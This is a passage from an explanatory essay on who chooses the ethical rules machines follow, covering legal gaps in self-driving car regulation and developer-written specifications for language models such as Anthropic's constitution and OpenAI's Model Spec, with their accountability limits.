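The law also leaves many questions open. For example, two doses of a painkiller may both be legal, but a robot still has to choose one. Germany took the lead in regulating self-driving cars with its Autonomous Driving Act in 2021, but *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation of moral dilemmas". Wright allows that a separate ethical system might guide machines when the law contains unresolved conflicts, but somebody would then have to choose the code for that system.

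### Developers and their written specifications

For language models, the developer currently makes most of these choices. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, which it rewrote in January 2026, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its own. Each company's staff write the document, although both have sought outside opinions. Businesses that build products on the models can change many default behaviours, and users can change some within the limits that remain. The developer also sets rules that neither group can override, such as bans on helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

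A developer has to give a model some defaults before anyone can use it, and publishing those defaults lets outsiders criticise them. But the people a model affects can't elect or remove those who write its defaults, so the objection to unaccountable overseers applies here on a much larger scale.

These documents also work differently from an axiom set. Developers use them to train a model, which has to interpret general language about honesty, harm and the like, and no proof shows that its conduct follows from the text. A prover can no longer use an axiom once a hospital deletes it from its robot's code, but a model may behave as before after a developer deletes a sentence from its specification, at least until the developer retrains it. Somebody would then have to test whether the change had worked.
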